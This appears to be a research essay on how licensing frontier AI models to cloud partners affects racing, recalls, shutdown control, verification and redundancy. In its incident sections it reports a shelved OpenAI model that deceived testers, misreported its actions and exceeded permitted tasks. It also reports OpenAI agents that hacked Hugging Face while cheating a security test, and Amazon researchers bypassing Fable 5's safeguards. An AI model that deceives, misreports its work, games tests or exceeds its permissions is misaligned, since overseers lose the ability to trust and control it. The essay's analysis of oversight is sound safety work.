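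A developer with a narrow lead risks losing it by pausing. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose controls need six more months of work after everything else is finished. A developer nine months ahead could do the work and still be first. If sharing had cut its lead to four months, it would have to skip some of the work or let a possibly less careful rival overtake it. It would also be reluctant to use safety measures that slow its AI down. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that would go ahead without safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

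Openness also has advantages. It lets outsiders check whether a system is safe, and Bostrom thinks developers can easily deceive themselves about this. It also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself, and companies that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods clearly good, but worries that sharing code and research would take away the leading developer's ability to pause.

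Licensing reaches far fewer organisations than publication, but large partners already have the computing power to use what they learn, so sharing training methods with one of them could shrink a developer's lead. Licensing only a finished model and the software to run it should have a much smaller effect.

### Whether a licensee is another actor

A company that only runs a copy of Claude or GPT has not entered the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because it has not trained a model. Its copy also doesn't add an independent chance of a dangerous system, because if training left a hidden flaw in the model, every copy has it, as Bostrom points out about AIs built from one template. A second copy can still increase the damage by serving the same model to more customers, perhaps with weaker monitoring.

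In decisions about releasing a model, by contrast, a licensee that can run the model alone is more like one of the actors in the unilateralist's curse. If the developer and each licensee had an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, adding one licensee would raise the chance that at least one of them releases it from 5% to 9.8%, and adding a second would raise it to 14.3%.

This calculation usually exaggerates the danger from most licensees. They usually sell models the developer has already released, so they make no separate decision about release. They may also see the developer's safety tests and reach the same conclusions. The extra risk comes mainly from models the developer is holding back and versions the licensee has altered.

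Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI partly covered the first case, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's internal models ended sooner than its rights to released ones. It offered less protection in the second case, because Microsoft could also fine-tune the released models. Fine-tuning creates another chance of a dangerous system to the extent that it changes how a model behaves.

#### Shared profits

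Partners also often have a financial interest in each other. As investors in Anthropic and sellers of Claude, Amazon and Google should mind less if Anthropic beats them to a breakthrough. In the two-team case where nobody's capability is known and µ is 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 37.5%.

That figure depends on both teams becoming less hostile. Google's shares in Anthropic give only Google a reason to welcome the other company's success. Bostrom recommends cross-holdings, in which competitors own shares in each other, but these wouldn't reduce hostility towards companies outside the partnership, and two allies might race harder against a third.

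Friendlier relations between partners may also not offset the risk from a new competitor. Suppose three developers are racing and one helps its partner become a fourth. If the two partners stopped minding which of them won, average enmity across the six pairs of rivals would fall by a sixth, but the formula for unknown capabilities requires it to fall by a quarter to keep the risk from rising. This estimate is rough because Armstrong and colleagues gave every pair the same enmity.

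A cloud company that earns a fee on every request has a reason to want new models early and may press the developer to release them. Shared profits would then reduce the rivalry between the two companies but encourage both to move faster.

#### Replacing a project or starting one

A licence reduces the number of developers in the race if the partner would otherwise have trained its own frontier model. Apple's decision to base its models on Gemini may be an example, although Apple might not have reached the frontier on its own. The number rises if the licence gives the partner the methods, income or experience to begin a project it would not otherwise have started.

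With three teams, an enmity of 0.5, µ at 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, the model gives a 33% chance of disaster. The chance falls to zero if a licence persuades one team to leave the race, and rises to 50% if a licence brings in a fourth team. The model is too simple for these figures to mean much, but they show why it matters so much what the partner would do without a licence.

The same deal can delay a partner's own AI project at first and help it later, as OpenAI's licence may have done for Microsoft. A partner that depends entirely on one developer also has a reason to start its own project in case the developer raises prices or cuts off access, so strict terms meant to prevent a new competitor may instead create one.

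### Who would be near the frontier anyway

The effect of one more licensee depends on how soon others will have a similar model without a licence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* (May 2026) that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

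The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same holds for Epoch AI's index, the lag is closer to eight months. An average can also hide large differences between skills. For example, an open model may match a closed one at mathematics but not at finding software flaws.

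For a typical model, a licensee adds to the number of organisations that could release something similar mainly during the first four to eight months. After that, anyone with enough chips may be able to run a comparable model, including people who would never have received a licence. In the formula for the unilateralist's curse, if n actors already have the model and each has a probability p of releasing it, one more actor raises the chance of a harmful release by p(1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, the increase is 4.8 percentage points when only the developer has the model and 0.4 points when 50 actors do.

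Those first months still matter if people use them to fix software that the new model could attack, or to find faults in the model itself. They matter more when the developer considers the model too dangerous to release, because a licensee could deploy it before anyone outside had an equivalent. Developers of open models may also stop publishing their best work, or fall further behind if they lose access to the closed models whose answers some of them allegedly train on.

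Close rivals also limit what a developer can gain by refusing licences. A developer whose rivals are four months behind cannot expect to keep its lead if it pauses for six months, even if it has shared nothing with a partner.

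## Coordinating and verifying limits when partners hold the same model

A developer that decides to pause may also be unable to stop its own model if a partner runs a copy. How much control the developer keeps depends on who operates each copy and who holds the encryption keys.

### The steps of a pause or recall

A pause stops use of a model temporarily, a withdrawal stops it permanently, and a repair replaces the model or its safeguards with a corrected version. In each case, the developer must first work out which files are affected. Besides the version customers use, there may be compressed versions for particular chips, fine-tuned versions, backups, and checkpoints (copies the developer saves during training). A flaw that arose early in training is probably in most of them.

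The developer then has to tell everyone who holds one of these files, so it needs an up-to-date record of the holders. It also has to decide how much to explain. A cloud company might reasonably refuse to cut off thousands of paying customers without being told why. But a full description of the flaw could help people exploit it before every holder has acted.

Next, someone has to stop the copies that are running.

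| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Who could refuse | What must change | How the developer could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner resells access to the developer's servers | Developer | No partner | The developer's own copies | Its own logs |
| Developer operates the model in the partner's data centre | Developer | Partner, if it can start copies itself | Running copies, and backups on the partner's disks | Its own logs; the partner's word about readable backups |
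| Partner operates the model | Partner | Partner | Copies in every region | Test requests, the partner's records, inspection |
| Partner may also modify the model | Partner | Partner | The same copies, plus every version built from them | The same methods, plus interviews with engineers |

A developer can cut off hosted access because the model runs on machines it controls, but it cannot shut off a readable copy on a partner's own machines. If the partner refuses to stop using that copy, the developer can sue, or withhold updates and the next model, but the old model can keep running in the meantime. The partner may refuse in good faith, because it thinks the developer is overreacting or that its own filters already deal with the problem.

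Repairing a model takes longer than shutting it down. A partner that has fine-tuned the old model must repeat that work on the corrected one and test the result. Its customers may have built software that relies on the old model's behavior, and may ask to keep it for a few more months. The flawed version stays in service until the last of them has switched.

The developer can open an ordinary customer account and send the model a question to check whether a partner has stopped selling it. This doesn't reveal whether the partner's own staff still use the model. Deletion is even harder to confirm, because showing an inspector an empty disk doesn't prove that the partner has no copy elsewhere.

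Encryption avoids much of this problem. If only the developer controls the decryption key, and nobody has extracted a readable copy, the developer can destroy the key and leave the encrypted files where they are. It would still have to make sure that any running copies shut down, perhaps by giving them permissions that expire every few hours.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. When a partner runs a readable copy of a model, only the partner has that ability. The bill's effect on licences would therefore depend on whether the duty falls on the developer, the company operating the model, or both.

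### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, without checking back.

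Reports differ on how final the decision is. Rai describes the release as shelved, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped it. Either way, OpenAI may have kept the weights. Rai reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open whether its own staff could keep using this one.

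OpenAI had restricted other models that summer. In August it paused internal work on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that it also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone could reactivate the model if OpenAI kept its weights.

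#### Whether a partner had a copy

It is not public whether Microsoft or any other partner had received GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the April 2026 terms, as Microsoft describes them, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what the products need. The model was due to launch in October, so Microsoft's engineers may well have been preparing for it by late September.

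Microsoft may also have stored the model without being able to read it. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, which presumably include GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything the models do, including their written reasoning. It also required the models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before anyone could use them internally. If OpenAI alone holds the keys to the checkpoints, it could withdraw the model from a host's machines without the host's help.

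#### Whether Microsoft could keep or release it

Microsoft's legal position depends partly on whether GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a product or as research, the category that included internal models under the October 2025 terms. OpenAI built the model as a product and then decided not to sell it. The companies have not explained whether such a decision turns a product into research.

Under the October terms, the answer would probably have made little difference in 2026, because Microsoft's rights to both categories were due to run for years. It matters much more if the April amendment ended the research rights. OpenAI might then be able to legally remove a model from Microsoft's licence by keeping it in-house, which it could not do before.

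A right to hold a model doesn't necessarily include a right to release it. The companies have not disclosed whether Microsoft needs OpenAI's consent to launch a licensed model, or whether OpenAI can order it to stop using one. Under the October summary, Microsoft may use models made after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is the closest the summary comes to a safety condition, and it is not defined.

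Microsoft would gain little from launching a model that OpenAI had publicly said failed its safety standards. Quiet internal use is more plausible, because outsiders would probably not notice it. The model would also be useful to Microsoft's programmers, since Rai reports that OpenAI designed it to handle complex tasks with less human help. Internal use could still be dangerous. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the agents that hacked Hugging Face were internal ones trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

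### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. The best-known account of how it worked comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whom Kevin Roose interviewed for The New York Times in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (2024).

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft launching the new version more widely.

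Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said a further review had found that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said it had approved them later.

OpenAI's independent directors were also slow to learn that Microsoft had skipped the review. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), they found out only because an employee mentioned it to one of them.

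This was a small test several years ago, and there is no sign that it did serious harm. It is still the clearest public example of a licensee giving users an unreleased model without the agreed approval. Microsoft's first answer is almost as worrying, because if Shaw made an honest mistake, Microsoft had no easy way to tell which model one of its own products had been running, information it would need to recall a model.

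A joint board could still be useful because a partner's engineers may understand a model well enough to challenge the developer's evidence, and because a shared decision is safer than two separate ones if both companies obey it. Such a board would need direct access to the partner's deployment records to enforce its decisions. It is not publicly known whether the board still exists or whether it considered GPT-6.1 Astra.

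### Who made the 2026 commitments

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the whole process.

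Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Neither company is on the White House's list of those it met on December 3 to discuss carrying out the accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Google is therefore the only one of the three large cloud partners known to have joined.

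The accord is one page long, legally unenforceable, and originally had no deadlines. At the December meeting, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They aim to complete a first board committee review and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

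The signatories did not clearly commit to controlling partners' copies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes them as writing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They also promised to monitor their models during deployment. Claude is Anthropic's technology wherever it runs, so that promise arguably covers Claude on Amazon's machines. But Amazon has not agreed under the accord to give Anthropic's auditor access to those machines. It would be even harder to say who is responsible for a version of GPT that Microsoft had fine-tuned, because OpenAI signed the accord but Microsoft, which would have made the changes, did not.

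#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September, when they separately pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Microsoft and Amazon were not part of those pledges. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customers' data and some details of model architecture.

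On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

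Employee-level access at Anthropic lets METR see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see. That access doesn't extend to Amazon's data centres or to customers' conversations with Claude there, which Anthropic apparently doesn't receive. But METR might be able to read the hosting contracts and ask engineers who holds the keys. It could then report whether Anthropic can shut down each copy of Claude, which outsiders currently have to guess.

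The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

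Anthropic's own standard says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Amazon and Google would not meet it because they are investors in Anthropic. They may know enough about Claude to catch a false claim, but they would lose money by exposing it. A partner's inside knowledge is therefore better used as evidence for an independent evaluator than as a replacement for one.

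### What inspectors would have to check

Research on verification has concentrated on agreements between governments, but inspectors would need much the same evidence to check an agreement between companies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy-use measurements and customs records, need little or no cooperation. Others need permission to enter a site, or chips that can report their location and activity.

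Verification usually starts with **chips**, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and few companies make them. Inspectors who know how many chips each company bought can ask to see them. Nvidia's signing of the White House accord could help, though its promises in the accord concern AI models, not monitoring features in its hardware.

Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so an undeclared one is hard to hide. Inspectors who visit can confirm that the chips are there, but they can't tell by looking whether the servers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

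Verifying **training runs** therefore requires evidence from inside the machines. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep detailed notes on each training run, and inspectors would later check that the notes account for the saved weights. They could do this by repeating small parts of the training on machines both sides trust. A company that had trained a larger model than it admitted would have saved weights it could not explain.

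Deployments raise further questions, including which version of the model is running, who is using it and whether its safeguards are on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could eventually check rules on both training and deployment. The checks would combine security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Some of this technology does not exist yet or has not been through serious attempts to defeat it. The study covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips.

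That limit matters because a partner can keep a withdrawn model running on far fewer chips. If a company has N chips, of which k are doing something forbidden, and inspectors check m chips at random, the chance that they catch at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and inspectors check 1,000 of them. They are virtually certain to find a forbidden training run that uses 10,000 chips. If the company is instead running a withdrawn model on 64 chips, they have about a 12% chance of finding it, and even 10,000 checks would raise that only to about 72%. These figures are invented, and they assume that inspectors can recognise the model and that the company cannot move it before they arrive. An employee willing to report a forbidden copy might be more useful than thousands of extra checks.

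#### Why large partners may be easier to inspect

Giving a model to Amazon, Google or Microsoft causes much less trouble for inspectors than giving it to hundreds of small companies. Governments know who the large partners are and where to serve a court order. Auditors already examine these companies' security, and US officials have obtained confidential records from them, including for the FTC's study of AI partnerships.

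Inspectors might have to visit these companies even if none of them had a licence. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from them, so anyone checking a limit on training would need to enter their data centres. The companies could help, because they can see how much power a customer uses and how many chips it rents. If a developer announced a pause but kept its chips running at full power, they could at least ask it for an explanation.

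This argument is strong for limits on training, where a licence adds few or no buildings to the list, but weaker for the recall of a particular model. If a host cannot read the weights, inspectors mainly need to confirm that the developer's copies have stopped running and that the host cannot get the keys. If the host has a readable copy and a licence to modify it, inspectors also have to search the host's products, research machines and fine-tuned versions. An ordinary security audit, which checks whether a company follows its stated controls, would not normally include that search.

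METR's review of developers' internal AI systems is a closer precedent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assesses companies rather than individual releases and intends to repeat the exercise, so it could cover a model that is never sold. However, the companies decided which unpublished information METR could disclose. Microsoft could agree to a similar review of the OpenAI models it holds. OpenAI would have the most leverage to ask for this review, and for a right to order deletion, before handing over the next model.

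## What redundancy protects against and what it does not

A partner's copy of a model can make a recall harder, but it can also provide redundancy by keeping a service running when the developer can't. This can matter for safety as well as convenience, because some people use frontier models to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

Users can lose a model through a data-centre outage, the collapse or paralysis of its developer, a legal or political cut-off, or a flaw in the model. In the table, a second host runs the model on the developer's behalf, while a second licensee has the right and the ability to run it without the developer.

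| Failure | Would a second host help? | Would a second licensee help? | Would a different developer's model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre outage | Yes, if it has spare chips | Yes, if it has spare chips | Yes, once customers adapt their software |
| Developer's collapse or paralysis | Only if it can run the model without the developer | Yes, with an ageing version | Yes |
| Legal or political cut-off | Only if the order concerns one host or country | Same as for a host | Usually |
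| Flaw in the model | No | Only if it can repair the flaw | Yes, unless that model has the same flaw |

A data-centre outage is the simplest failure to plan for, because any other site with a running copy can take over. A pure reseller is no help if the developer's servers are down. If only the developer can release the decryption keys and its key service fails, no host can start a new copy. The arrangement that best protects weights from a host therefore also makes the host less useful in an emergency.

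If a developer goes bankrupt or loses most of its staff, a licensee can continue to run the version it has, but would also have to keep it safe. People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer normally builds the filters that block them. A licensee without a strong safety team might keep the service running while its safeguards became steadily more out of date.

### The Fable 5 cut-off

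In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic's newest models unavailable on every cloud at once. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The controls, imposed on June 12, barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

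The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said it would re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Having three large hosts had not protected customers, and an American licensee would presumably have faced the same restrictions. Anthropic's other models remained available, according to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, so customers could still switch to those.

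About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), they argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous, but also that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at this work. If the second point is right, defenders could have made up for much of the loss by switching to another model. Switching might not work next time. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, whoever developed it.

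### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known case of a partner preparing to continue without a developer began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and built its models into many products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about his reaction in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, he said his priority had been continuity for Microsoft's customers, and that he had feared OpenAI's employees would leave en masse.

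Within days of Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI's CEO, Microsoft announced that it was hiring him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI research team (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Nadella told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". He said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft could keep serving the product and continue the joint work on its own, because it had the people, the computing power and the data.

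The claim about the product is credible, because Microsoft ran the data centres and Nadella said its engineers also tuned the low-level code that runs the models on chips. The claim about continuing the research is harder to accept, since Microsoft kept relying on OpenAI's models for years. But if enough researchers had followed Altman, Microsoft would have had the models, the chips and the people who knew how to build the next version. Nadella also had customers to reassure, and he said in the same interview that he remained committed to the partnership.

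Microsoft's position weakened the power of OpenAI's board to stop the company. The directors could dismiss Altman and, in principle, end OpenAI's work, but its existing models could have kept running on Microsoft's machines, and much of its research might have resumed at a company the board did not control. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Altman but later feared that the decision could destroy the company, according to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026).

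Altman returned within days, though it is unclear how much Microsoft's licence contributed. Nadella acknowledged helping him return, but Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports that Nadella denied pressing the board to reinstate him. Microsoft could have hired OpenAI's staff without a licence, and the fear of losing them may have mattered more. The board's public complaint was about Altman's honesty, not a dangerous model, so nobody learned whether Microsoft would have kept running a model that OpenAI's directors had declared unsafe.

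#### Collapse or safety shutdown

A partner with the right to keep running a model if the developer fails can use that right to defeat a shutdown that the developer orders for safety. A contract could try to separate the two cases by letting the partner run the model alone after a bankruptcy but not after a safety withdrawal. An independent trustee could hold the decryption key and decide which had happened.

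A trustee would have struggled to decide in November 2023 because the board gave a vague public reason, and Nadella testified that he repeatedly asked directors for details without getting a meaningful explanation. A partner that earns a great deal from a model will also be inclined to call a shutdown a collapse. In recorded testimony, a Microsoft executive put the company's OpenAI-linked revenue at nearly $9.5 billion by March 2025.

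After Sam Altman's firing, Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Advance notice would help a partner keep its customers' services running, but it would also give the partner time to resist a shutdown or make sure it could continue without the developer.

### Copies of one model fail together

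Extra hosts protect only against failures that affect one host at a time. Suppose each host is down a share d of the time, independently of the others, and the model itself is unavailable everywhere a share q of the time, because of a legal order or a serious flaw. A customer who can use k hosts then has no model for a share of the time equal to

q + (1 − q)d^k.

If d is 1% and q is 0.5%, a customer is without the model about 1.5% of the time with one host and 0.51% with two. Adding more hosts cannot bring this below 0.5%. A customer using two different models, each on a different host, would be without both about 0.02% of the time if the failures were independent. These figures are invented, but Fable 5's suspension of more than two weeks would alone put q at about 5% for that year.

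A second copy adds even less when the user wants a second opinion. Suppose a model misses 10% of the serious flaws in a piece of software. If a different model also misses 10%, and its misses are independent of the first model's, the two together miss only 1%. Another copy of the first model would miss mostly the same flaws, so the total would stay close to 10%. Model outputs are partly random, so asking again can catch an occasional slip, but it is unlikely to catch flaws the model consistently misses.

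Different developers' models aren't fully independent either. They learn from much of the same public text, and some developers allegedly train on answers from other companies' models. A second developer's model is still a much better check than a second copy of the same model, though not as good as you would expect from the 1% figure.

Copies do have one advantage when something goes wrong, because the same repair should work on all of them that nobody has modified.

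### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, defenders at Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the company's servers during a cybersecurity test. To reconstruct the attack, the defenders needed a model with different safeguards more than they needed another host.

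Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, and did in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the passwords and other credentials in the log from leaving its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models for this work when the two companies made contact.

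According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. A customer could not count on one model to help where the other refused, because the same company had decided what both should refuse.

Amazon's copy of Fable 5 would probably have refused too. When AWS, Amazon's cloud division, began selling the model, it said that Mythos 5, the version without the safety classifiers, was available only to a small group of customers (AWS, 2026). It also says that Anthropic's extra rules on data retention, safety review and access for the next version, Fable 5.1, apply wherever that model is offered (AWS, 2026). A defender who turns to a host bound by such rules gets more computing power but faces the same restrictions.

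A licensee with the right to change the safeguards could have helped. Classifiers are small, separate AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests, so whoever operates the service could switch them off for one customer. Removing refusals that the developer trained into the weights takes fine-tuning. Microsoft's October 2025 licence covered OpenAI's fine-tuning code, so Microsoft might have been able to offer a defender a less restricted version of GPT, if its contract allowed that. Microsoft would have had to verify quickly that the customer was the victim, since an attacker could make the same claim.

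With open-weight models, nobody makes that check. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models as "abliterated", meaning someone has removed their refusals. In the same month as the breach, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the signatories' view that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

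Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers could also approve defenders in advance for a less restricted version of a model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. Neither option requires giving a partner the right to change the safeguards.

### Partners as a check on developers

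A technically strong partner might also notice that a model is dangerous and warn others or refuse to sell it. Any customer can test a model's answers, but a host may also see how people use it. IT Brief Australia reports that under the rules for Fable 5.1, Amazon can keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its staff review them for safety. Amazon could therefore spot misuse that Anthropic cannot see. A licensee with readable weights could also remove the model's refusals to measure what it could do without them.

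A partner cannot test a model it has not received, and often has to rely on what the developer tells it. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board. If her account is right, a senior executive inside the company was given false information about a safety review, and a partner would be easier to mislead.

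#### Microsoft and Grok 4

Microsoft reportedly delayed its own sale of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Throughout July its staff attacked the model to look for weaknesses, soon after the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler messages on X. One source described some of the early results as "very ugly", according to Dataconomy (2025). Microsoft prepared a private preview instead of offering the model to all its Azure customers, and later put it on general sale.

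This is the clearest public case of a large partner holding back a model, though the account of the test results depends on an anonymous source. Microsoft controlled only its own marketplace, so xAI could offer Grok elsewhere without its permission.

#### Amazon and Fable 5

Amazon's findings led to a much more drastic intervention. Its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials the evening before the export controls. At least five other companies contacted the government. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and sold Fable 5 itself, so a partner with a financial stake may still report problems to the government.

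It is less clear that the alarm was justified. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic has the better argument on severity, although it relies heavily on its own tests. But it then built a filter in less than three weeks that it says blocks the technique over 99% of the time, which lends some support to the complaint that it should have acted sooner. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests.

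Amazon could have found this flaw without hosting Fable 5, because the technique used only prompts. Its direct access to the White House probably mattered more than its technical knowledge of the model. Kahn notes that it is unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic. This matters because Amazon also builds its own models, and a competitor can gain by exaggerating a flaw. There is no public evidence that Amazon did so.

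#### Reasons to stay silent

A partner that publicised a flaw could lose money and draw attention to its own decision to sell the model. It is more likely to speak up when its own customers are in danger than when the risk is uncertain and years away. Outsiders can't count the times a partner found a problem and said nothing, so the Grok and Fable cases don't show how reliably partners disclose flaws.

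Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's cloud division welcomed the proposal in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. An agreed scale would make it harder for a partner to exaggerate a flaw or for a developer to dismiss one. But Anthropic's proposal mentions no duty for partners to report flaws, so a partner could still keep a serious one to itself.

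## Whether fewer frontier developers would be safer

Amazon could test Fable 5 and complain to the government because it was a separate company with its own researchers. If a single organisation trained every frontier model, fewer outsiders would have the skill to find its mistakes or a reason to report them. Customers would have no alternative if that organisation kept its best models to itself, and it would attract the most determined thieves. The case for fewer developers is that they would race less, give thieves fewer targets, and be easier to bring into an agreement.

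These arguments are mostly about who trains models. Licensing mainly changes who can run them, so some of the arguments need adjusting before they apply to licensing.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the arguments about centralising AGI development one at a time. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for very powerful AI. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the essay, call it a rough research note. They define centralising as merging all the West's AGI projects or closing all but the leading one. They treat the West as more or less the United States, because they count Google DeepMind as effectively American and assume AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the US and China to matter. They would count five companies training models under strict rules as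 five projects.

#### Racing

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, but Davidson and Hadshar think this might reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and a government could use regulation to restrain several companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

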